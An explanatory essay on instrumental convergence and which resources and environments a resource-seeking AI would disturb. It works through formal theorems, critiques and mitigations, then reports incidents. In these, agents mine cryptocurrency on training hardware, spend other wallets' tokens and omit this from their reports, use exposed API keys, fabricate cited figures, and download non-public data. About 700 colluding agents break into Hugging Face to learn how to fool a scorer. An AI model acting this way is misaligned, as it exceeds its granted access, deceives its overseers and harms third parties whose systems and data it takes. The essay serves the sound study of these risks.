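# Which resources and environments a resource-seeking AI would disturb, and why

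## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI system that works towards a large goal may need energy, materials, computing hardware and space, even if the goal has nothing to do with them. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, gave an early example. He imagined a program whose task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. In the version retold in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), the program might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs more efficiently.

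The task is only about numbers, but pursuing it takes physical resources. A search through possible proofs goes faster on more processors. Processors run on electricity, nearly all of which ends up as waste heat, so more processors need more power plants and more cooling, by air or by water. All of this equipment takes up land, and its metals, glass and silicon come from mines and factories. Predicting what the program would disturb therefore depends much more on the engineering of power stations than on number theory. The question is which parts of the physical world a system of this kind would reshape, in what order, and which parts it would damage as a side effect.

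Minsky's example, the Riemann hypothesis, may no longer be an open problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, one of which claims a partial result on the hypothesis. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and each published result took on average the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, according to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians ran several checkers over it and found no gap. If that report holds, the hypothesis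 was proved without turning the Earth into supercomputers, and Minsky's example was a poor guide to how much computing a hard problem takes. His reasoning still holds, because it requires only that more computing would keep helping with some goals after the first data centre is full.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because that helps it get something else. For Minsky's program, the proof is the final goal, and the processors, power and land are instrumental goals. In this literature, an agent is any system that selects actions for their predicted results, and "wants" refers to that selection, not to feelings. The agent doesn't need a built-in desire for the things it gathers. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares this to air travel,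 where nearly everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, without needing an urge to buy tickets.

In the broad sense that the argument requires, a resource is anything an agent can possess that lets it do more. Energy, matter, computing hardware, money, space and time are all resources.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first set out the general claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive for resources, because all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work), and "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources".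 His standard example was a robot that values nothing except winning chess games against good players. More computing power improves its search for moves, and money buys chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, as Omohundro (2013) wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives*. It also has a reason to acquire resources early, since it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them. The danger comes from the concerns its goal leaves out. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, remarks that such systems do not start out with any particular care about whom they hurt in getting resources. Omohundro also expected them to economise, making every joule and every atom count. Economising reduces the resources the robot uses for each win, but it doesn't limit the total, because the robot can use whatever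 it saves to play more games.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its present name. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so a very capable system might care only about calculating digits of pi, counting the grains of sand on one island, or making as many paperclips as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still share many instrumental goals, because some things, including resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The paperclip maker became the standard illustration, largely because its product is so harmless. Such a system need not be hostile to anyone to have a use for all the metal and power within reach.

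Bostrom also argued that a machine could use far more hardware than it needs to run its own mind, even if it had no rivals and so lacked the desire for status that partly drives people to pile up wealth. He reasoned that the value of a resource depends on what the available technology can make of it, and that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. Extra computers would let the system run faster and longer, extra material would supply backups and defences, and such projects "could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources". Even an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep building instruments to check the count, since each new check would slightly raise its confidence. This holds only if the extra checking takes away nothing the agent cares about, a condition that Bostrom states but later retellings tend to drop. He also noted that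 expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot gather resources easily, or if equally powerful agents have already taken what was available.

Both men argued from what an ideal planner would do rather than from the behaviour of a working system. Benson-Tilsen and Soares later restated the argument as a formal model, which makes its assumptions easier to inspect but does not show how well they fit a real machine.

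### Why one can predict what an agent takes without predicting its plans

It may be possible to predict what a system will achieve without predicting how. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with chess, in response to critics who say nobody can forecast anything about a system far more intelligent than its forecasters. A person playing a very strong chess program can't predict its next move, since anyone who could would play as well as the program, but can be very confident that it will win. As the program gets stronger, its moves become harder to predict and the result becomes easier. Similarly, a forecaster may have no idea whether a capable system would buy its electricity, build its own power plants or persuade someone to hand theirs over, but may still be fairly sure that it would try to end up with more electricity.

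What the comparison can predict depends on how narrowly one describes the strategy. Arbital illustrates this with another plane ticket. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco would help a traveller get there, but that is no reason to expect anyone to buy it when a $400 ticket would also work. To show that agents would converge on a strategy, one has to show that no better strategy lies outside it. "Acquire resources" easily meets this condition, since it is hard to think of a large goal that is easier to achieve without any, but "acquire resources by digging with pickaxes" does not, because many better methods exist.

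The prediction that the AI would seek energy is therefore firm. The prediction that it would choose sunlight over uranium is weaker, and any prediction about a particular desert is weaker still. Physics helps even when the AI's plan is unknown, because a machine cannot use more energy than it collects and must get rid of the heat. Bostrom cautions that a superintelligence might exploit undiscovered physical effects, so calculations from known physics show only what known methods would allow.

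An agent's tendency to gather resources can have exceptions, just as a chess program usually protects its pawns but will give one up to force checkmate. An agent would leave a forest or an ore body alone if another action did more for its final goal, or if the goal itself gave weight to the forest. Designers might also deliberately build systems that do not accumulate resources. The claim about resource-seeking covers what most goals would favour by default, not how often real developers will produce such goals.

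### Direct use, by-products and who is acting

An agent can disturb its surroundings in two ways. In direct use, it disturbs something because it wants that thing. A by-product is a disturbance that the agent causes without wanting it. Suppose Minsky's program puts a data centre in a wooded valley. It uses the ground directly, and the trees too if it burns them for power. It also uses the river directly, as a coolant, but the deaths of fish in the warmer water are a by-product. Both kinds of disturbance can occur in the same place, and neither requires a malicious goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of a system directed to cure cancer, which might build more and more robotic laboratories and damage the biosphere in the process.

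The distinction matters because the two kinds of damage stop for different reasons. The agent stops using the trees when it finds a cheaper fuel. The river stops warming when the data centre closes or moves its heat elsewhere, when the warm water starts to hinder the machines, or when somebody makes the agent pay for the warming. A thing's value to the agent is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will suffer. Heat from machines a continent away may destroy a reef or a glacier that is of no use to any machine.

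It also matters whether the AI or the people running it decide to use more resources. *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI says it put its frontier model to work on the most famous open problems in mathematics only after hearing that its competitor Anthropic had solved at least one of them. OpenAI says it then put millions of dollars of computing into the effort. This outwardly resembles Minsky's story, in that a great deal of hardware goes to a hard conjecture. But the people running OpenAI chose to spend the money because of rivalry with another company, so the spending didn't require the model to want anything.

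The growth of data centres is good evidence about what computing needs, but almost no evidence about what an AI would do if the choice were its own. People often mistake this growth for a sign that AI systems are already seeking resources. Some cases will be mixed, such as when an agent that manages a company's purchasing proposes a new site and a director approves it. Whether the site counts as the agent's doing depends on whether the director had a real chance to refuse.

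### Units and three anchors

A joule is a unit of energy, roughly the work of lifting a small apple by a metre. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy flows, and equals one joule per second. A large power station delivers about a billion watts, or one gigawatt, and a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts, or 10^12 watts. People often confuse energy with power, as in the phrase "terawatts per year". A terawatt is already a rate, and a machine that draws one terawatt for a year uses about 3.2 × 10^19 joules.

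| Anchor | Power in watts | Power in terawatts | Multiple of human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 20 | 1 |
| Absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10^17 | 120,000 | 6,000 |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^13 |

The figure for human energy use covers fuel for heating, transport and industry as well as electricity. Divided among roughly eight billion people, it comes to 2,500 watts each, about 25 times the heat a resting human body gives off.

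Absorbed sunlight is the solar power that the whole Earth takes in. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun. The Earth intercepts the sunlight crossing a disc of about 1.275 × 10^14 square metres, or about 1.74 × 10^17 watts. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 per cent of this back to space, which leaves roughly 1.2 × 10^17 watts.

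The Sun's total output can be calculated from the same 1,361 watts, which is the power crossing each square metre of an imaginary sphere around the Sun with the Earth on its surface. The sphere has a radius of 1.496 × 10^11 metres and an area of about 2.81 × 10^23 square metres, so the Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Only about one part in 2.2 billion of this light strikes the Earth. An industry confined to the Earth's share of sunlight could grow to at most 6,000 times present human energy use, while the Sun gives out about three billion times what the Earth absorbs.

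### The steps of the estimate

The estimate starts with motive, because without a motive the later figures would describe only what people might choose to build. It then runs in this order:

1. Motive: whether an agent would take resources from a place to which it is indifferent, meaning that its final goal does not depend on the state of that place.
2. Observed behaviour: what AI agents have in fact taken so far, as a check on the argument from motive.
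3. Needs: how much power, water, land and material computing uses at present.
4. Tolerance of surroundings: which features of the Earth machines depend on, and which they could lose without harm to themselves.
5. Growth on Earth: how far automated mines, factories and power plants could expand if they built more of themselves without human labour, and what their waste heat would do.
6. Living things: what plants, animals and people are worth as fuel or as material, and what happens to them as occupants of land.
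7. Space: whether sunlight and matter beyond the Earth would replace the Earth's resources or add to them.
8. The price of restraint: how much an AI would give up if it left the Earth alone.

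## Would an agent take resources from places it does not care about?

If an agent left alone everything it did not care about, most of the Earth would be safe, since few goals concern any particular forest, river or town. The physicist Frank Tipler has similarly argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares test this reasoning with a model whose mathematics they call elementary.

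### Regions, actions and resources

In the model, the universe consists of n separate regions. Each region i has a state s_i, such as "forest standing" or "forest felled". At each time step, the agent chooses an action a_i for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state, T_i(a_i, s_i).

Actions may require resources. At each step, the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions and can keep some idle. Its options in a region depend on what it has allotted there. Each region then returns less than, as much as or more than the agent put in, and these returns join the idle resources to form the new pool. A smelting technique can also be a resource, because having it lets the agent turn ore into steel. The model can represent a distant planet as a region where no action has any effect until the agent has acquired and spent the resources needed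 to travel there.

The agent's goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each state of the universe a number for how well it serves the goal. This number is a sum over regions:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

The agent's utility depends only on the final state of each region, and the agent follows a strategy that gives the highest total utility its resources permit. It is indifferent to region i if U_i, its utility from that region, is the same whatever the region's final state, so anything it does there is only a means to increase its utility from other regions.

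### Cheap lunches, free lunches and three theorems

A cheap lunch is a course of action in one region that may borrow resources from outside, gives all of them back, and at some point produces something extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that borrows nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate cheap lunches with solar panels, which take energy to make and later give it back. Suppose a set of panels takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours to build and then delivers 500 kilowatt-hours a year for 25 years. It gives back the energy used to build it after two years and ends with a surplus of 11,500 kilowatt-hours. Strictly, the definition requires the agent to have everything back at the end of each time step, so these panels qualify only if a step lasts at least two years. Free lunches are rarer in practice, because even gathering firewood takes a machine that could be used elsewhere.

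A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if it borrows only what the strategy leaves idle or has already assigned to that region.

Theorem 1 applies when U_i is constant, meaning that the agent values all states of region i equally. If b is an optimal strategy and region i contains a cheap lunch compatible with b, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from region i. If b takes nothing from region i, adding the lunch to it produces a strategy that does take resources there. The lunch borrows only spare resources and returns them, so everything elsewhere proceeds as before and ends in the same state. Region i may end up very different, but this doesn't change the total utility, so the new strategy is also optimal. Because the two strategies are tied, the agent so far has no reason to prefer taking the resources or leaving them alone.

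Theorem 2 breaks the tie. Let u be the best total the agent can reach in all the other regions without anything from region i. Suppose that a cheap lunch in region i yields enough, beyond what it borrows, to carry out some plan p in the other regions, and that

U(p) > u

Then every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i. A strategy that takes nothing from the region achieves at most u + c, where c is the constant value the agent gives to region i. Taking the lunch and carrying out p achieves U(p) + c, which is more. The theorem holds even if the agent has no hostility towards the region, as long as the extra resources help somewhere.

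Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care. Let Δu_i be the largest difference between the values the agent gives to any two states of region i, so that Δu_i measures the most it could lose there. If

U(p) > u + Δu_i

then every optimal strategy still takes new resources from region i. At worst, taking them turns the region from the state the agent likes best into the one it likes least. That costs Δu_i, and the gain elsewhere, U(p) − u, is larger.

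The inequality means that caring about a place protects it only if the caring outweighs what the place's resources would add elsewhere. Suppose an agent can achieve a total value of 100 elsewhere without using a certain valley, and 130 with the valley's timber and water, so those resources are worth 30 to it. If the agent values the intact valley at 20 more than a ruined one, it takes the timber and water. If it values the intact valley at 40 more, and every way of using the valley would ruin it, the agent leaves it alone. Very little caring would be enough to protect a place whose resources add very little.

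Theorem 3 does not apply below the threshold, so an agent that would never clear the valley may still collect its dead wood if the wood is worth more to it than the resources used to collect it. "Takes new resources" can also mean taking a single branch, and none of the three theorems shows that the agent would strip a region bare.

### The Bit Universe, worked by hand

That stronger result comes from a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X, where X means the cell can no longer be used. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the final number of 1s, weighted by region.

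In a simple example, an agent starts with no energy, and there are two regions of three cells each. Region A shows 0 0 0 and has weight 1. Region H, where people live, shows 1 0 1 and has weight w.

If w is zero, the agent is indifferent to H. Without touching H, it can burn one cell in A and use the energy to flip another, which leaves X 1 0 and a total of 1. Burning the last 0 as well would give it energy but leave nothing to flip. Burning all three cells in H instead gives it enough energy to flip every cell in A and reach a total of 3, so it burns everything in H.

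Now let the agent care a little, with w = 0.1. The most that region H can be worth to it is 0.3, for three 1s. The cells of H are still worth 2 as fuel, since they raise the total in A from 1 to 3. Theorem 3 applies, because 3 is more than 1 + 0.3, and the agent again burns all of H. Working through the other combinations gives these best outcomes:

| Weight of H | Final state of A | Final state of H | Total |
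|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 | X X X | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 1 1 | X X X | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1 1 X | 1 X 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 X X | 1 1 1 | 7 |

The agent's behavior changes at weights of 0.5 and 1. Between them, it keeps the two 1s in H and burns only the 0. Above 1, it sacrifices cells in A to perfect H. H does not end as it began, with 1 0 1, at any of these weights. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the agent gives a region any positive weight, at most one 0 survives there. They conclude that people with preferences about region H would probably not get what they want from such an agent, even one that cares about the region.

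The scope of that conclusion depends on the utility function, which here rewards only 1s. If the agent instead assigns region H a value of v when it stays exactly 1 0 1 and zero otherwise, leaving H alone brings 1 + v and burning it brings 3, so the agent leaves H untouched whenever v is greater than 2. An agent can therefore have its own reasons to leave a place alone, but only if it values the place as it is. An agent that would prefer some improved version of the place could be as destructive as one that is indifferent to it.

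### What the model assumes

The agent in the model always finds the best strategy, which would take something close to omniscience, while real systems use rules of thumb and approximations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their theorems give little information about which strategies a particular limited system would discover. They claim only that a system that roughly maximises utility would strip a region if a perfect maximiser would do so and the system could work out how. Turner (2022) partly supports this claim in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which shows mathematically that incentives to seek power arise under a wide range of decision procedures, including imperfect ones, so long as adjusting their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead to power-seeking.

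However, developers do not choose settings at random, so a share of possible settings is not a forecast. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) calls this the problem of designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about developers, so at most they show that developers need to exercise some judgement.

The regions in the model are also independent, so what happens in one can affect another only through the agent's pool of resources. Burning region H, for example, cannot warm region A or poison its water. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this unrealistic, since physics has no such boundaries. This matters for predicting damage to the Earth because the model leaves out by-products, and the theorems don't include the harm that stripping one place would do to another that the agent uses. The model also leaves out the agent's own machinery, because it treats the agent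 as outside the world it acts on.

The model treats rivals as part of the environment. It assumes that the agent can predict how others will respond and plan around them, but doesn't specify how. In the model, an agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than force or other means would. Earlier writers had argued instead that capable machines would behave well because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. Whether trade is the better option depends on how strong the agent is compared with everyone who might resist it. An agent no stronger than a large company would usually do better to buy the land it wants. If it could rearrange the region in ways that people could not prevent, it would have no such reason to pay.

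### Is a useful resource one that an agent would seek?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow rejects Bostrom's inference that, since resources are useful, many agents would pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends not only on how useful it would be, but also on what the agent would have to give up, the risks, and the alternatives.

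Some defenders answer that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligent system. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires, which nobody knows. His reply works better for some downsides than for others. Whether an agent minds spending an afternoon on paperwork depends on its desires, but spending one joule to gain ten leaves any agent that can use energy nine joules better off.

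Gallow also asks what one could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. In larger or longer decisions, he finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and the bias towards later choices is a poor substitute for one because it can favour risking death. If the safe option leaves no further choices, but surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another, the agent is more likely to pull the trigger, other things being equal.

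This result seems to contradict Theorem 2 because the two start from different agents. Gallow's agent has desires about whole worlds, including which act it performed, so it is almost never exactly indifferent to what happens to the valley, whereas Theorem 2 assumes indifference. Gallow thinks that assumption leaves out too much, since even an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose human atoms. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many places an AI's goal would cover. Theorem 2 fits an AI with a narrow goal well, since a goal such as settling a conjecture includes nothing about valleys. A system that has absorbed human opinions about nearly everything is closer to Gallow's agent, although its desires would be far from random.

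Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the convergence claim. His agent also has random final goals and maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position allows everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing hardware can put an agent in this stronger position, but he calls the connection tenuous because treating any resource as useful for every aim takes some idealisation.

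Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the prediction often fails. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent would choose. In one case from his proof, applied here to ten possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and dreads the tenth gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the tenth, against 11/12 from the other option. An agent that wants only one of the ten gets 3/12 by raising its probability, against 1/9 by ruling out another. Which option gives more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent would be happy with.

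The prediction becomes firmer again for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless it requires very large sacrifices or their prospects are already excellent. He thinks convergence may be rather uninformative when many agents have comparable power and even the strongest cannot hope for near-absolute power. The account of trade in the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model likewise makes the danger depend heavily on how strong the agent is relative to everyone else.

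Another objection is about how much an agent would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that some things would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which evidence for the first two doesn't establish. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An artificial agent might likewise have several goals that restrain one another.

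In terms of Theorem 3, such scruples add to Δu_i, so Thorstad's objection is that the theorem's defenders haven't shown that the inequality would hold. He describes two forms of misalignment serious enough to matter. An agent might give far too little weight to human disempowerment (a small Δu_i), or it might value some other goal so strongly that achievable progress on it outweighs even a large loss (a large U(p) − u). Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents so badly misaligned, and points to the moral understanding of language models. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Turner's reply to arguments of this kind is that a system may know what people want and still not act on it. GPT-4o's refusal of an imaginary plan is also weak evidence of what an agent would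 do with a real one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition" (quoted in Tarsney). That may be close to a truth of logic, but whether a given kind of AI system would seek power is an empirical question. A system could plan skilfully towards its goal and, because of its training, never consider a plan that involves seizing anything. Decision theory does not rule out such systems, and only observation can show how common they are.

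### Goals that stop short

An agent has the least reason to take resources when its goal is one it can finish. Suppose region A in the Bit Universe already shows 1 1 1 at the start. Burning region H would then add nothing, so Theorem 2 no longer applies and only the tie from Theorem 1 remains. Even a slight disadvantage to burning H would break the tie in favour of leaving it alone. Whether an agent can finish depends on the exact wording of its goal. Bostrom's maker of exactly 32 paperclips can finish if its goal lets it stop at the first correct count, but not if it must be as sure of the count as possible.

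One proposal is to build agents that satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any plan that is good enough. Such an agent would not be under pressure to take everything, but it would not be forbidden to either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are not convinced that this would be safe, because the agent could meet its standard by building a second agent that maximises, and its goal would give it no reason not to.

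A short deadline can also keep an agent from taking resources from places it does not care about. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it would be irrational. Similarly, after one year the solar panels have used 1,000 kilowatt-hours and returned 500, so an agent whose goal expires then would not build them. After three years they are 500 ahead. A deadline protects a place only if it arrives before the resources there would yield more than the agent put in. An agent with only a week might ignore an undeveloped mine but still use the coal already piled beside it. There will also be demand for systems that run factories or research programmes for years, which gives them time to invest.

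Another remedy is to penalise the agent for causing disturbance. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, rewards an agent for its task and penalises it for changing its own ability to carry out a range of other tasks. This produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and in more complex simulated environments, even when the other tasks were random. In effect, the penalty raises Δu_i without anyone having to list the places worth protecting. But the penalty has to be large enough, and success in simulated worlds doesn't show that the method would work for a highly capable agent on Earth.

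Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't deny that designers have such options, and they say their model does not prove that powerful AI systems are dangerous. The model concerns powerful, autonomous systems that maximise something. They see two ways to avoid danger from those systems, which are not to build them or to give them goals that value the places people live in. Even if designers give one agent a modest goal, that goal does not restrain other agents.

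### The net-gain test

In the model, Tipler's argument from abundance fails for an agent that does have an open-ended goal. Whether such an agent would disturb a forest depends on whether the forest adds anything to what the agent would have without it. The usual mistake is to compare the sizes of the two sources and conclude that the forest is safe because the Sun gives off far more energy than any forest contains.

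Suppose an agent can get 1,000,000 units of energy from a desert, after subtracting the energy used to extract it, and 10 units from a wooded valley by using 1. The agent has 1,000,000 units with the desert alone and 1,000,009 with both. The valley adds nine units no matter how much energy the desert supplies. To show that the valley is safe, one would have to show that taking it uses more than 10 units, or that the agent has no use for another nine.

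Richer sources elsewhere can still delay an agent from taking a place's resources, because using its equipment there means giving up what it could gain elsewhere. If its only construction crew could gain 50 units in the desert in the time it takes to clear the valley, then clearing the valley sets the agent back 51 units, including the 1 unit it uses up, and the valley is safe for now. Once the desert is full, or the agent has crews to spare, clearing the valley sets it back only 1 unit. Abundance elsewhere therefore affects the order in which an agent takes things more than it affects which things it eventually takes. The agent must also subtract the expected losses from people who defend the place, and any payment it cannot avoid. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that the Earth's biosphere would yield a net gain, given how readily people have drawn a surplus from it, but that is a judgement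 about physical quantities and not part of their proof.

A thing is at risk of being taken for direct use by an agent that is indifferent to it when taking it brings a net gain, even if far richer sources exist elsewhere. If the agent cares about the thing, the net gain must also exceed what the agent itself would lose by changing it.

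## What AI agents have taken so far

AI agents have taken processor time, money and account access that nobody had granted them. The agents in these cases are language models that can run programs and use online services as they work through a task step by step. Their behavior offers some evidence on whether real systems apply anything like the net-gain test.

Most of the cases come from developers' training runs and tests. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automatic scorer rewards the attempts that succeed, and the rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. This process alone may explain why agents took some of the resources.

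### Processor time

Teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME to carry out long tasks, mostly in programming. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how ROME practised in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside them.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network. Other traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing long calculations. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, which was reasonable, since criminals often hijack other people's computers for mining. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records,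 they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible.

In one episode the agent opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud. It also took graphics processors, the main chips used in AI training, away from training and used them to mine cryptocurrency. No one had prompted it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

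*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of an agent's tool use under reinforcement learning, and concludes that current models are badly underdeveloped in safety, security and controllability. The team then wrote training tasks with hidden opportunities to breach security, and paired them with examples of safe solutions to teach the model to avoid such breaches.

The phrase "instrumental side effects" combines two different explanations, because a side effect need not serve any goal. Mining coins would have been instrumental if the coins had helped ROME pass its programming tests, but nothing in the report suggests that they could, and the mining took processors away from training. The developers had also trained ROME on code from about a million public software projects, and mining programs are common in public code, so the agent may have reproduced a familiar pattern.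 The report's account of the incident doesn't quote the agent's reasoning or specify how many processors it diverted and for how long, so the agent's motive remains unclear.

### Money

The motive is much clearer in a case from OpenAI. On 26 June 2026 an internal model was updating a prototype program for trading cryptocurrency, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). The work included deploying smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Sepolia charges a fee for this in test tokens, which have no market value. OpenAI had not given the model a wallet containing tokens, and did not allow it to spend from wallets it might find.

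Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* recounts that the model first tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then checked 362 accounts whose keys were effectively public, found one that held enough, and paid the fee from it. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning, including the question "But using public known key/funds ethically?" The model decided that the tokens were worthless and as good as abandoned, and went ahead. Its final report announced success without mentioning whose tokens it had used. OpenAI discovered this only on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring, and published its findings on 15 October with the amount redacted.

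This is close to a textbook instrumental goal. The task required a fee, and the model turned to other people's wallets only after the permitted way of getting tokens had failed. It stopped searching once it had found enough, and none of the press accounts describes it collecting more. Like Gallow's milk errand, the task was small and short, so the model had little reason to hoard. OpenAI interprets the model as having relied on its own judgement about likely harm instead of the owner's permission. Because that judgement rested partly on the tokens being worthless, the case doesn't show that the model would have taken real money.

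Other agents have spent their own users' money. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, reportedly placed a $31.43 grocery order for someone who had asked only for a price comparison (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1028*). In an unverified post on OpenAI's user forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a programmer describes a bill of $453 for one day. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had used up the programmer's subscription, so it wrote a program that continued the work through a service that charges by use. The key that made the payments possible was in the folder where the programmer had started the agent. The programmer had assumed that agents stop before spending money, because another company's agent, Claude Code, had always done so.

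### Account access

Access to an account can be worth more to an agent than cash, because it gives the agent direct use of data and machines. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists six incidents that OpenAI published in September. In one, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed API key, a kind of password that lets a program use an online service, and used it without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. In another, a model had calculated the right list of large lakes, but its instructions required a citation from a web browser. It put its own file on the internet without asking so that it could cite the file.

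OpenAI published four more reports in October, including the one on the Sepolia payment. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company classed two as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives the details. A model that was supposed to look for public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. Another downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. A third reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. It kept developing its method after it had found another way to answer the question, and even after the task was over.

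By mid-October OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents, but that number doesn't measure how strongly agents seek resources. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that its reports describe individual instances and do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. A developer that watches its agents more closely will find more incidents even if the agents haven't changed. Calculating a rate would also require counting the runs in which an agent had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

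### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied at OpenAI's offices the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research.

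The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal software store. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Over the following days they obtained login credentials, an outside computing environment and administrator access to the software store. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

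Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a narrower aim than getting as much power as they could. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers that the test asked for, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs, with clues to how the scorer worked. Learning to fool the scorer seems to have mattered more to them than stealing solutions, since many were already sure that their tasks had none. In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts.

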